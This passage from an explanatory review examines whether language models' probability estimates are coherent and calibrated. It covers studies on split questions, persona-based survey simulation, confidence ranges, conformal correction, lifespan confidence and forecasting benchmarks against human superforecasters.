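Potash compared the models on 95 items, with 1,590 prompts for each model. To separate incoherence from instability, the study asked a subset of the questions in three wordings. If a residual is about +0.3 in every wording, the model's judgments conflict. If it is +0.3, 0 and −0.3, the answers are unstable but don't lean either way. With $\bar r_i$ for the average residual of comparison $i$ over the three wordings and $\hat\sigma^2$ for the typical variance between wordings,

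$$\text{persistent residual}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}}$$

The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three residuals. When the result under the root is negative, Potash sets it to zero. This correction serves the same purpose as the noise floor that Shah and colleagues simulated for census areas.

| Model | Mean residual | Mean gap, percentage points | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
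|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Averaging answers across wordings should therefore help GLM more than Gemini, although their intervals overlap too much to be sure. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but made large errors on a few that persisted across wordings. Its persistent residual exceeds its mean residual because the persistent residual is a root-mean-square, which gives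 large errors more weight.

A fixed correction wouldn't repair these models, because their residuals mostly differed from item to item. Longer reasoning didn't help either. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Because models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that drew more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

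The residual depended heavily on the type of item. When the prompt gave every number and the item concerned only sources or faults, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. The table shows the harder groups.

| Model | Faults, words | Sources, words | Linked claims, numbers | Linked claims, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
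| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

In fault diagnosis, verbal descriptions alone caused little trouble for models other than GLM. The largest residuals came from linked claims described in words, where the model has to both choose its own numbers and keep track of several statements and sources.

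Every item has a correct answer, so Potash could also check whether incoherent answers were less accurate. They were in every model, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer. When the residual exceeded 0.5, that error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was at most 0.1. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Even when the residual was small, the direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. For the verbal items, some of that error may only reflect how a model translates a word such as "usually" into a number.

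A large residual also doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the indirect estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all items, the indirect estimate was closer 39 to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so splitting the question didn't reliably improve accuracy.

### Dividing a population into described groups

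Splitting a question seems to work better when the states are groups of people. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf and colleagues use a binary tree to repeatedly split a population in two. A tree might split adults by sex, for example, and then each sex by age. The researchers describe each group to a model in words and ask for an estimate. They then weight the estimates by group size, add them up at different levels of the tree, and compare each total with a direct estimate for the whole population.

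The totals often disagreed, across several subject areas and frontier models. Wolf and colleagues looked most closely at persona prompting, in which a model answers as a member of the group described. There they found the macro fallacy, in which totals built from finer groups were often closer to human data than the direct estimate. The effect held when they changed the structure of the tree or the estimation task, and a technique they call implicit prompting recovered part of it. They conclude that models contain information about subgroups that they don't reliably use when estimating for the whole population.

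However, the total can improve without accurate estimates for the groups. If $w_g$ is a group's share of the population and $e_g$ is the error in its estimate, the error in the total is $\sum_g w_g e_g$. Dividing the population more finely can therefore improve the total even when the group estimates are poor, as long as their errors cancel. It won't help if every group estimate is wrong in the same direction by as much as the direct estimate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example in which one group prefers an option with probability 0.8, another prefers it with probability 0.2, and a model reverses the two. If the groups are equally large, the total is exactly right, although each group estimate is off by 60 percentage points.

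Real surveys give some reason to doubt the models' knowledge of subgroups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models also rarely reproduced which groups differ most. These results are compatible with the macro fallacy, because the baseline is the true average, which someone who needs a model's estimate wouldn't have. But they suggest that some of the improvement in the totals may come from errors cancelling out.

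Dividing a population more finely can also make the overall estimate worse. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) had GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 answer two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large US survey. They created 395 personas from combinations of sex, race, education and religion, calculated the probability of each answer from token probabilities, and combined the results using the survey's weights.

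On abortion, the total depended on how detailed the personas were. With up to three characteristics, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly answered that a woman should always be able to get an abortion. When the personas also specified a religion, the leading answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second, so the most detailed personas produced the wrong leading answer.

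The answers on immigration were more consistent, but only because the models gave nearly every persona the same answer, and a model that ignores the persona would be perfectly consistent. GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models put over 95% of the probability on a single answer for almost every persona. Among the real respondents, over 95% of a subgroup gave the same answer in about 30% of subgroups. That figure is probably inflated, because the average subgroup had only 16 respondents and some would agree by chance.

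Li, Li and Qiu suggest that models give the majority answer because training rewards them for matching people's opinions, and always giving that answer produces the most matches. This can't be the whole explanation, since pre-training favours probabilities that match the real frequencies, but it could apply to later training that rewards preferred answers.

The accuracy measure in their study has the same problem. It is also the chance of a match, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. On abortion, GPT-4 scored 0.49, higher than the 0.44 scored by the survey's own distribution of answers.

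### Why the answers might not add up

A mismatch may come from poor arithmetic rather than contradictory beliefs. The researchers did the final multiplication and addition themselves, so a model could make mistakes only in the individual answers. In Potash's simplest items, the models calculated those almost perfectly. In the linked claims with explicit numbers, the prompt left little to interpret, so Haiku's mean residual of 0.38 probably reflects mistakes in a longer calculation. GPT-6.1 Sol's residual on those claims was only 0.01, so it could evidently do the calculation. Its residual was 0.16 when words replaced the numbers, perhaps because it gave the same words different values in different calls. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the survey results, because choosing an answer as a persona requires hardly any calculation.

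Potash's design also rules out two ways a model could appear inconsistent without being so. Every call included the same records, so differences in the information supplied can't explain the inconsistency, as they could with the census areas. The models also supplied their own probabilities for the hidden states, whereas Li, Li and Qiu took the group sizes from the survey. A model that assumed different sizes could fail Li, Li and Qiu's test even if its estimates were consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that 80% of one group and 30% of another support a policy, and that the first group makes up 60% of the population. Its coherent estimate for the whole population is 60%. If the survey puts the first group at 40% of the population, the researchers will calculate 50%.

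A model can also interpret related questions in incompatible ways when they are asked in separate calls. DeepSeek did this on one of Potash's causal items, which concerned another set of batteries. When asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if a technician imposed slow charging, it answered 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity (132 of 196). Its answers to the other questions were all correct and implied 0.605. In effect, it had ignored the word "imposed", and GLM made the same mistake once. Potash's three wordings would not expose every misreading, because they varied only the opening phrase, such as "How likely is it that". Questions that specified the hidden state always used the same supposition, that a completely reliable check had revealed it.

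This explanation is harder to exclude for the simulated surveys. Without a persona, a model may answer for itself, and with one it answers as a single person. Neither prompt elicits the share of a population that would choose each option, and those shares are what must add up. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), asking models directly for a distribution of answers, instead of a single answer, cut their distance from the human distribution by more than half on one survey. A stricter test would have the model estimate the shares in each group, the size of each group and the shares in the whole population, so that all the numbers come from the model and describe the same population.

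## Ranges and confidence levels for numerical estimates

Ranges around a number form nested claims too. If a town has between 4,000 and 6,000 residents, it also has between 2,000 and 8,000, so a coherent model gives the wider range at least as high a probability. An experimenter can ask for a range at a given confidence level or for the confidence level of a given range. DanRKAlex's p10 and p90 for bird counts gave only one range per question, so they could not show whether a model's ranges widen properly as the requested confidence rises.

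### Asking for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of Fermi problems from the Science Olympiad, a student competition. One question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is $10^{13}$. The model replies with two whole numbers, $L$ and $U$, giving the range from $10^L$ to $10^U$. The researchers set aside 500 questions for testing and asked for ranges at several confidence levels.

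On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time. Requesting a higher confidence level made little difference to coverage, for example with GPT-4o mini.

| Requested level | Stated ranges | Ranges built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

These figures also show that the model's ranges were incoherent. Coverage fell from 63% for the 90% ranges to 59% for the 95% ranges, which could not have happened if every 95% range had contained the 90% range for the same question. On at least about 4% of the questions, the true value must have been inside the 90% range but outside the 95% range. Run-to-run noise could explain this, since the model answered each request separately.

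For the last column, Epstein and colleagues asked for a single whole number, read the probabilities of the possible first tokens, and collected the most probable numbers until their combined probability passed the requested level. The token probabilities evidently contained uncertainty that the stated ranges left out. The resulting ranges still had a worse average interval score than the stated ranges at 90% (33.3 against 27.9, lower being better), but a better one at 99% (191 against 238).

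The main tests used small models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok. The answer format is also coarse, because a model can widen a range only by a factor of ten at a time. If a model believes that $10^3$ to $10^5$ has a 96% chance of containing the answer, it can reasonably give that range for both 90% and 95%. This could explain why coverage stayed flat, but not why coverage was so low, since rounding a range outwards raises it. Errors in the reference answers, which are approximate, could lower coverage, because a model that gives a single correct power of ten is marked wrong if the reference is off by one power.

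### Correcting the ranges afterwards

Conformal prediction is a way to correct ranges using questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues used this version:

1. Collect the model's ranges for $n$ calibration questions, and score each by how far the truth $y_i$ lies outside the range: $s_i=\max(L_i-y_i,\;y_i-U_i)$. The score is negative if the truth is strictly inside.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
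3. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the score at position $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ and call it $q$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. Extend both ends of every new range by $q$.

Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 powers of ten. The ranges contained the truth for five of the nine. For 80% coverage, $k$ is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 2. A new range of $10^4$ to $10^6$ therefore becomes $10^2$ to $10^8$.

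This works if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the widened range contains the true value. This holds regardless of how the model produced its ranges.

On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the target for every model. It also lowered the average interval score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level, so the improvement in coverage outweighed the extra width.

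The guarantee holds only on average over all questions. Since the correction adds the same amount to every range, coverage can still be too low for hard questions and too high for easy ones. High confidence levels also require many calibration questions. A 99% range needs at least 99, because with fewer, the required position $k$ is past the end of the list.

Exchangeability fails if someone calibrates on competition questions and then asks about company revenues. It can also fail when only the model's settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) includes a test on multiple-choice questions, where the method returns a set of answers instead of a range. The target coverage was 70%. One Qwen model's coverage was almost exactly that when the calibration settings matched those in use, but 7.8 percentage points too low in the worst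 mismatch.

### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model can have a sensible distribution for the answer but draw on only part of it in any one reply. They call this a perception tunnel. Let $F$ be the model's full distribution, and let $\beta$ be the share of its probability inside the tunnel. The tunnel starts at a random point $I$ between 0 and $1-\beta$ on the probability scale, and the model treats what is inside as the whole distribution. When it gives a range for level $1-\alpha$, the ends are at these points of the full distribution:

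$$F(L)=I+\frac{\alpha\beta}{2}, \qquad F(U)=I+\beta\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the range holds $\beta(1-\alpha)$ of the full distribution. If that distribution is calibrated, this is also the coverage. (An appendix prints the share as $(1-\alpha)/\beta$, which can exceed 1 and does not follow from the assumptions.)

For GPT-4o mini, the best fit is a $\beta$ of about 0.65, which predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 65%. The observed coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, each with a margin of error of about four points with 500 questions. The tunnel hypothesis therefore fits reasonably well, but so does the simpler hypothesis that coverage is about 62% whatever level is requested. Requesting 50% ranges would distinguish them, since the tunnel hypothesis predicts coverage of 33% and the simpler one still predicts 62%.

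The hypothesis also implies a remedy, which is to request the same range many times and combine the replies. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6 and an experimenter requests a 90% range. Across the replies, the lower end varies between the 3rd and 43rd percentiles of the full distribution, and the upper end between the 57th and 97th. Each range covers only 54% of the distribution. But the 5th percentile of the lower ends is the 5th percentile of the full distribution, and the 95th percentile of the upper ends is its 95th percentile. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any $\beta$, though it would not help a model whose full distribution is wrong.

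Larger models do respond to the requested confidence level. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for ranges for 1,000 quantities in the news, such as the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. As the requested level rose from 80% to 90% to 95%, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all widened their ranges, but by too little, so the gap between requested and actual coverage grew.

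That growing gap is some evidence for the tunnel. If a model's errors followed a bell curve and its ranges were 30% too narrow, coverage would be 63%, 75% and 83% at the three levels, and the gap would shrink from 17 points to 12. With a tunnel whose $\beta$ is 5/6, coverage would be 67%, 75% and 79%, and the gap would grow from 13 points to 16. Occasional very large errors would produce a similar pattern, though, because slightly wider ranges would still miss the true values.

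### Too narrow or in the wrong place

Better models still give 90% ranges that contain the true value less than 90% of the time. In the main test of QuantSightBench, models could search a collection of news articles before giving a range. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. Coverage also fell as the quantities grew, and for most models it dropped from over 80% for true values between 1 and 10 to under 65% for those above 100,000.

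*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found much lower coverage when 11 models were asked for 95% ranges around population statistics. Coverage was between 9% and 44% for every model at every level of reasoning effort, and more effort did not consistently improve it. GPT-5.2's coverage was only about 20% in this study, whereas GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each reached about 75% on QuantSightBench.

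The wording may explain part of this difference. One question asked for the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, with a "95% confidence interval". For a survey percentage, that term normally refers to the survey's sampling error, which is small when hundreds of people respond. A model that gave that margin would state a range far narrower than its own uncertainty about the figure.

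Hobor and colleagues also applied a conformal correction, which brought coverage near 95% in most cases. It divides each error by the width of the stated range, so the same correction works for both percentages and salaries. The resulting multiplier $\hat q$ was typically between 2 and 5. They describe this as expanding the ranges two to five times, but their formula extends $\hat q$ full widths on each side of the estimate, which makes the new range 4 to 10 times as wide. They had at most 30 calibration questions for each group. With 30, the formula for a 95% range uses the largest of the 30 scaled errors, so one bad estimate can determine the width of every range.

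Widening a range is an inefficient fix when the estimate itself is far off. On questions about American health, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) tested 24 models by giving them a report on a partly played strategy game and asking them to forecast later quantities. The researchers then replayed the game 1,000 times from the same point to compare each forecast with a distribution of outcomes. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained 90% of the outcomes, but they contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model.

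Lee and colleagues caution that low coverage alone doesn't show whether a range is too narrow or in the wrong place. In their results for forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the stated 75th percentile 55.8% of the time on average. If the ranges were centred correctly but too narrow, that figure would be below 50%, so many of the forecasts must have been too low. A simple rule that added the average change from other games beat every model, but the models did not see those games. The experiment used the lowest available reasoning settings, so it may understate what the models can do.

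### What a prior worth five samples means

*OpenEstimate*, by Renda, Ross and Andreas, asks models for a whole probability distribution. A distribution gives a range for every confidence level, and its central 90% range always lies inside its central 99% range. This guarantees that the answers are coherent, so the benchmark tests only their accuracy and calibration.

*OpenEstimate*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, has 178 statistics on jobs, company finance and health. The researchers calculated them by filtering public or commercial datasets with up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few of these figures are likely to appear in a model's training text.

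The model chooses a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and states its parameters. According to the prompt, the distribution should express uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals. A model with little uncertainty about adults' average weight should give a narrow distribution, even if individual weights vary widely.

Such a distribution is a prior, a statement of belief before seeing data. Renda and colleagues compared the models' priors with estimates from a few randomly chosen members of the group, and found that the priors were about as informative as five samples. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{5}$, or about 9 kg. A prior as informative as five samples would be about that accurate, and halving the error would take a sample of 20 people.

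The usefulness of a prior from OpenAI's o4-mini varied by subject. The table shows how often the prior was closer to the truth than the sample was, and how often adding the prior to the sample improved on the sample alone.

| Subject | Prior beats 5 samples | Prior beats 30 samples | Prior improves 5 samples | Prior improves 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
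| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

In health, the prior was worth between 10 and 20 samples by this measure, and in jobs it was worth fewer than five. In finance, it did as well against 30 samples as against five. This may reflect the data more than the model's knowledge, because a few companies raise enormous sums, so the average of even 30 companies can be a poor estimate.

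Even the weak priors on jobs were useful when combined with data. A prior's usefulness depends on its calibration, because its stated uncertainty determines its weight. Suppose a model estimates 90 kg, a sample gives 80 kg, and each has a standard error of 9 kg. The combined estimate is 85 kg. If the model is overconfident and states a standard deviation of 3 kg, its prior receives nine times the weight of the sample, and the combined estimate is 89 kg, even though the two estimates are equally accurate.

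The priors were often miscalibrated. If a model's normal distributions were calibrated, 80% of the true values would lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of its estimates. In finance, the range that included 80% of them was about three standard deviations even for the best models. All the model families also tended to overestimate. On CRPS, which depends on both accuracy and calibration, o4-mini did about as well as five samples in finance (a ratio of 1.01) but much worse in jobs (2.42). Its prior could therefore match five samples in the accuracy of its estimate but do worse when the whole distribution is scored.

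These models date from 2025 or earlier. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the reasoning effort made little difference.

### Confidence in a predicted lifespan

Michael and colleagues reversed the task by fixing the range and asking for the confidence. Their benchmark, LifeEval, gives a model the sex of an American and an age that the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

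Because the question concerns a random member of a large group, the experimenters can calculate the probability that the prediction is close enough. They use the Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the probability $q_i(s)$ that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies before the next birthday. For a minimum age $a$, a prediction $k$ and a radius $r$, the true probability is

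$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and the sum includes only ages the person could still die at. Suppose a man has reached 90 and the model predicts that he will die at 91, with a radius of one year. Using invented death rates of 16%, 18% and 20% at ages 90, 91 and 92, the calculation is:

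| Age at death | Chance of reaching that age | Death rate at that age | Chance of dying at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.000 | 16% | 16.0% |
| 91 | 0.840 | 18% | 15.1% |
| 92 | 0.689 | 20% | 13.8% |

The prediction has a 44.9% chance of being within a year of the true value. A model that stated 60% would be overconfident by about 15 percentage points. This score does not depend on whether a single prediction happens to be right, whereas a benchmark that records only hits and misses needs many questions to estimate the same probability.

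A model may change its prediction when the radius changes, so its ranges need not be nested. A coherent model's confidence still should not fall as the radius grows, because it could keep the old prediction and have at least as good a chance of being right.

The 11 models' average confidence rose as the radius widened, but far too little. It went from 34.2% at a radius of one year to 80.5% at 20 years, while the true probability went from 9.6% to 92.0%.

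| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being close enough | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The best possible predictions would have scored 56.8%, so both groups predicted lifespans nearly as well as anyone could. They differed mainly in how well they judged their own predictions. Reasoning may not be the only cause of this difference, because the chat models included older and smaller ones, such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B.

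Some models may also have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in none from GPT-4o. Among answers with no such evidence, reasoning models were still better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.133 for chat models. However, three of the five reasoning models had only 35 to 45 such answers each.

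### The hard-easy effect

LifeEval shows the hard-easy effect, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in people in 1977. Confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Michael and colleagues measured the effect by defining a question's difficulty as one minus the best achievable probability and calculating how fast overconfidence rises with it. A slope of 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty. A model that predicts well but always gives the same confidence has a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. The slope was 0.604 for GPT-4o and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

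The same preregistered study included five other question sets, and confidence tracked difficulty poorly on those too. On logic problems from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, it was right 93% of the time with an average confidence of 79%. Difficulty also depends on the model. OpenAI's o3 was right on 97% of the same logic problems, with an average confidence of 82%.

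A model can show a hard-easy effect even when nothing is wrong with its judgment. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 90% chance on the other half, but can't tell which are which. It should then state 70% every time, and it will be perfectly calibrated. But an experimenter who sorts the questions by difficulty will find it overconfident by 20 points on the hard ones and underconfident by 20 points on the easy ones.

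Random error can also produce the effect. When the right confidence level is near 10%, errors have more room to push stated confidence up than down, and near 90% the reverse is true. Chance also affects measured accuracy, so a question set on which a model was unlucky looks harder than it is, and the model looks overconfident on it. Michael and colleagues regard such noise as the simplest explanation.

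LifeEval rules out some of these possibilities. It calculates difficulty from life tables, so a model's bad luck can't make a question look hard. Each question gives the radius, age and sex, so the model has the information it needs to recognise a hard one. Noise in the stated confidence remains possible, but it would have to be biased upwards. The models' average confidence at radii of one year and 20 years fits a weighted average, with 56% of the weight on the true probability and 44% on a constant of about 66%. A pull towards the average true probability, which was about 53% over all questions and models, would produce a hard-easy effect without overall overconfidence, but the models' confidence averaged about 61%.

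### Rounded confidence

Models also tend to give round numbers. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence values were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a probability by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain an error of 25 points at a radius of one year.

Language models often state their confidence using only a few values, which can harm calibration. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of the confidence levels it gave. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 for 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

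The scale affects the confidence that models report. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, every model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones somewhat better. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the worst results. When they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models still gave answers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range.

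## Forecasts of real events

Somebody had already measured most of the quantities in the previous section, so a model might have read some of the answers during training. Questions about events that happen after a model's training data end avoid this problem, because the model can't be confident merely from remembering the outcome. Forecasts also involve uncertainty that no amount of reading can remove. For example, someone who knew everything about two football teams could still only give odds on a match between them.

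The disadvantage is that each event happens only once. There is no source of true probabilities like the life table used in LifeEval, so measuring calibration takes many questions.

### Three hundred questions from an exchange

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test based on questions from the American exchange Kalshi. Traders there buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Each contract has written rules for what counts as a yes, which avoids most disputes like those that affected *Accipiter*. The test's 300 questions closed in October and November 2025 and were mostly about sports, politics and entertainment.

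Five models received each question and its rules, with instructions to reason, answer "yes" or "no", and give a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer is "yes". The instructions also included being calibrated. The last two columns of the table show how many times each model answered "no" and how many times it gave "yes" a probability below 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Answered "no" | "Yes" below 50% |
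|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |

Nel concludes that models of similar accuracy differ threefold in calibration error. GPT-5.2 had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) despite writing far more reasoning than Claude, and Nel takes this as evidence that extended reasoning harms calibration.

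However, the differences in ECE probably come more from how the models interpreted the prompt. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It evidently stated its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. When it answered "no" with 95% confidence, the scoring treated this as a 95% chance of "yes". If the event didn't happen, the Brier penalty was 0.90 instead of 0.0025. DeepSeek and Kimi seem to have made the same mistake on most of their "no" answers and Qwen on about half, while Claude rarely did.

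The average confidence in the table avoids this problem because it counts a 5% chance of yes as 95% confidence in no. By that measure, all five models were overconfident, by amounts ranging from 4.5 points for Claude to 16 for Qwen, with GPT-5.2 at 14.8. Nel did not run GPT-5.2 at a lower reasoning setting, so we can't tell from the results what effect the extra reasoning had.

The error rate at high confidence doesn't depend on the misread number either. Nel reports that when the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 27% of the time on average. The rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 32%. Their simple average is 25%, and weighting the models by how many of these high-confidence answers they gave raises it to about 27%.

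With 300 questions, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is too wide to rank the five models. Chance also inflates ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same probabilities as Claude would have an expected ECE of about 0.06, half of Claude's 0.120. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) handles this problem better in a similar test by comparing each pair of models on the questions that both answered and giving a confidence interval for the difference.

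Only 40% of the events happened, so always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time. DeepSeek's "yes" answers were right 55 times and wrong 41 times, so it got only 14 more questions right than always answering "no" would have, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving every event a 40% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.24. Claude did slightly better, at 0.227. The other four did worse, at 0.339 to 0.433, partly because of the misread number.

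The models had no access to news. A trader in November could check the latest polls or injury reports, while Claude had only training data that ended in April 2025. KalshiBench is therefore weak evidence of how accurately these models forecast when they can search. The lack of news excuses overconfidence less than it excuses inaccuracy, because a forecaster with old information should state less confidence.

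### Models, crowds and experts in 2026

Forecasting systems that can search for news do much better. By late 2026, the best of them were about as accurate as expert human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark with 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the other half from databases; one such question is whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen by a given date. The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

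*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a gap of 0.017 by early 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The group also included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

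This comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters answered questions in 2024 that the newest systems were never given. The institute links the two groups statistically and warns that the link becomes less reliable with time. Later that month, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters more directly, by having both answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, lists the scores of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

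| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 scores is statistically distinguishable from zero. In spring, the two teams had 99 questions in common, and the 95% interval for the score ran from −4.9 to 2.4. In summer, four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot.

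These results are for specialised systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. Betting markets remain hard to beat. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the summer's tournament, and none had a better Brier score than the market.

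In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the same prompt to 65 bots, each built on a model at a particular setting, and scored them against one another. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points at high reasoning effort and 6.5 without that setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9 and 6.2. The intervals overlap, but both models scored higher with high reasoning effort, contrary to Nel's conclusion that reasoning harms forecasts.

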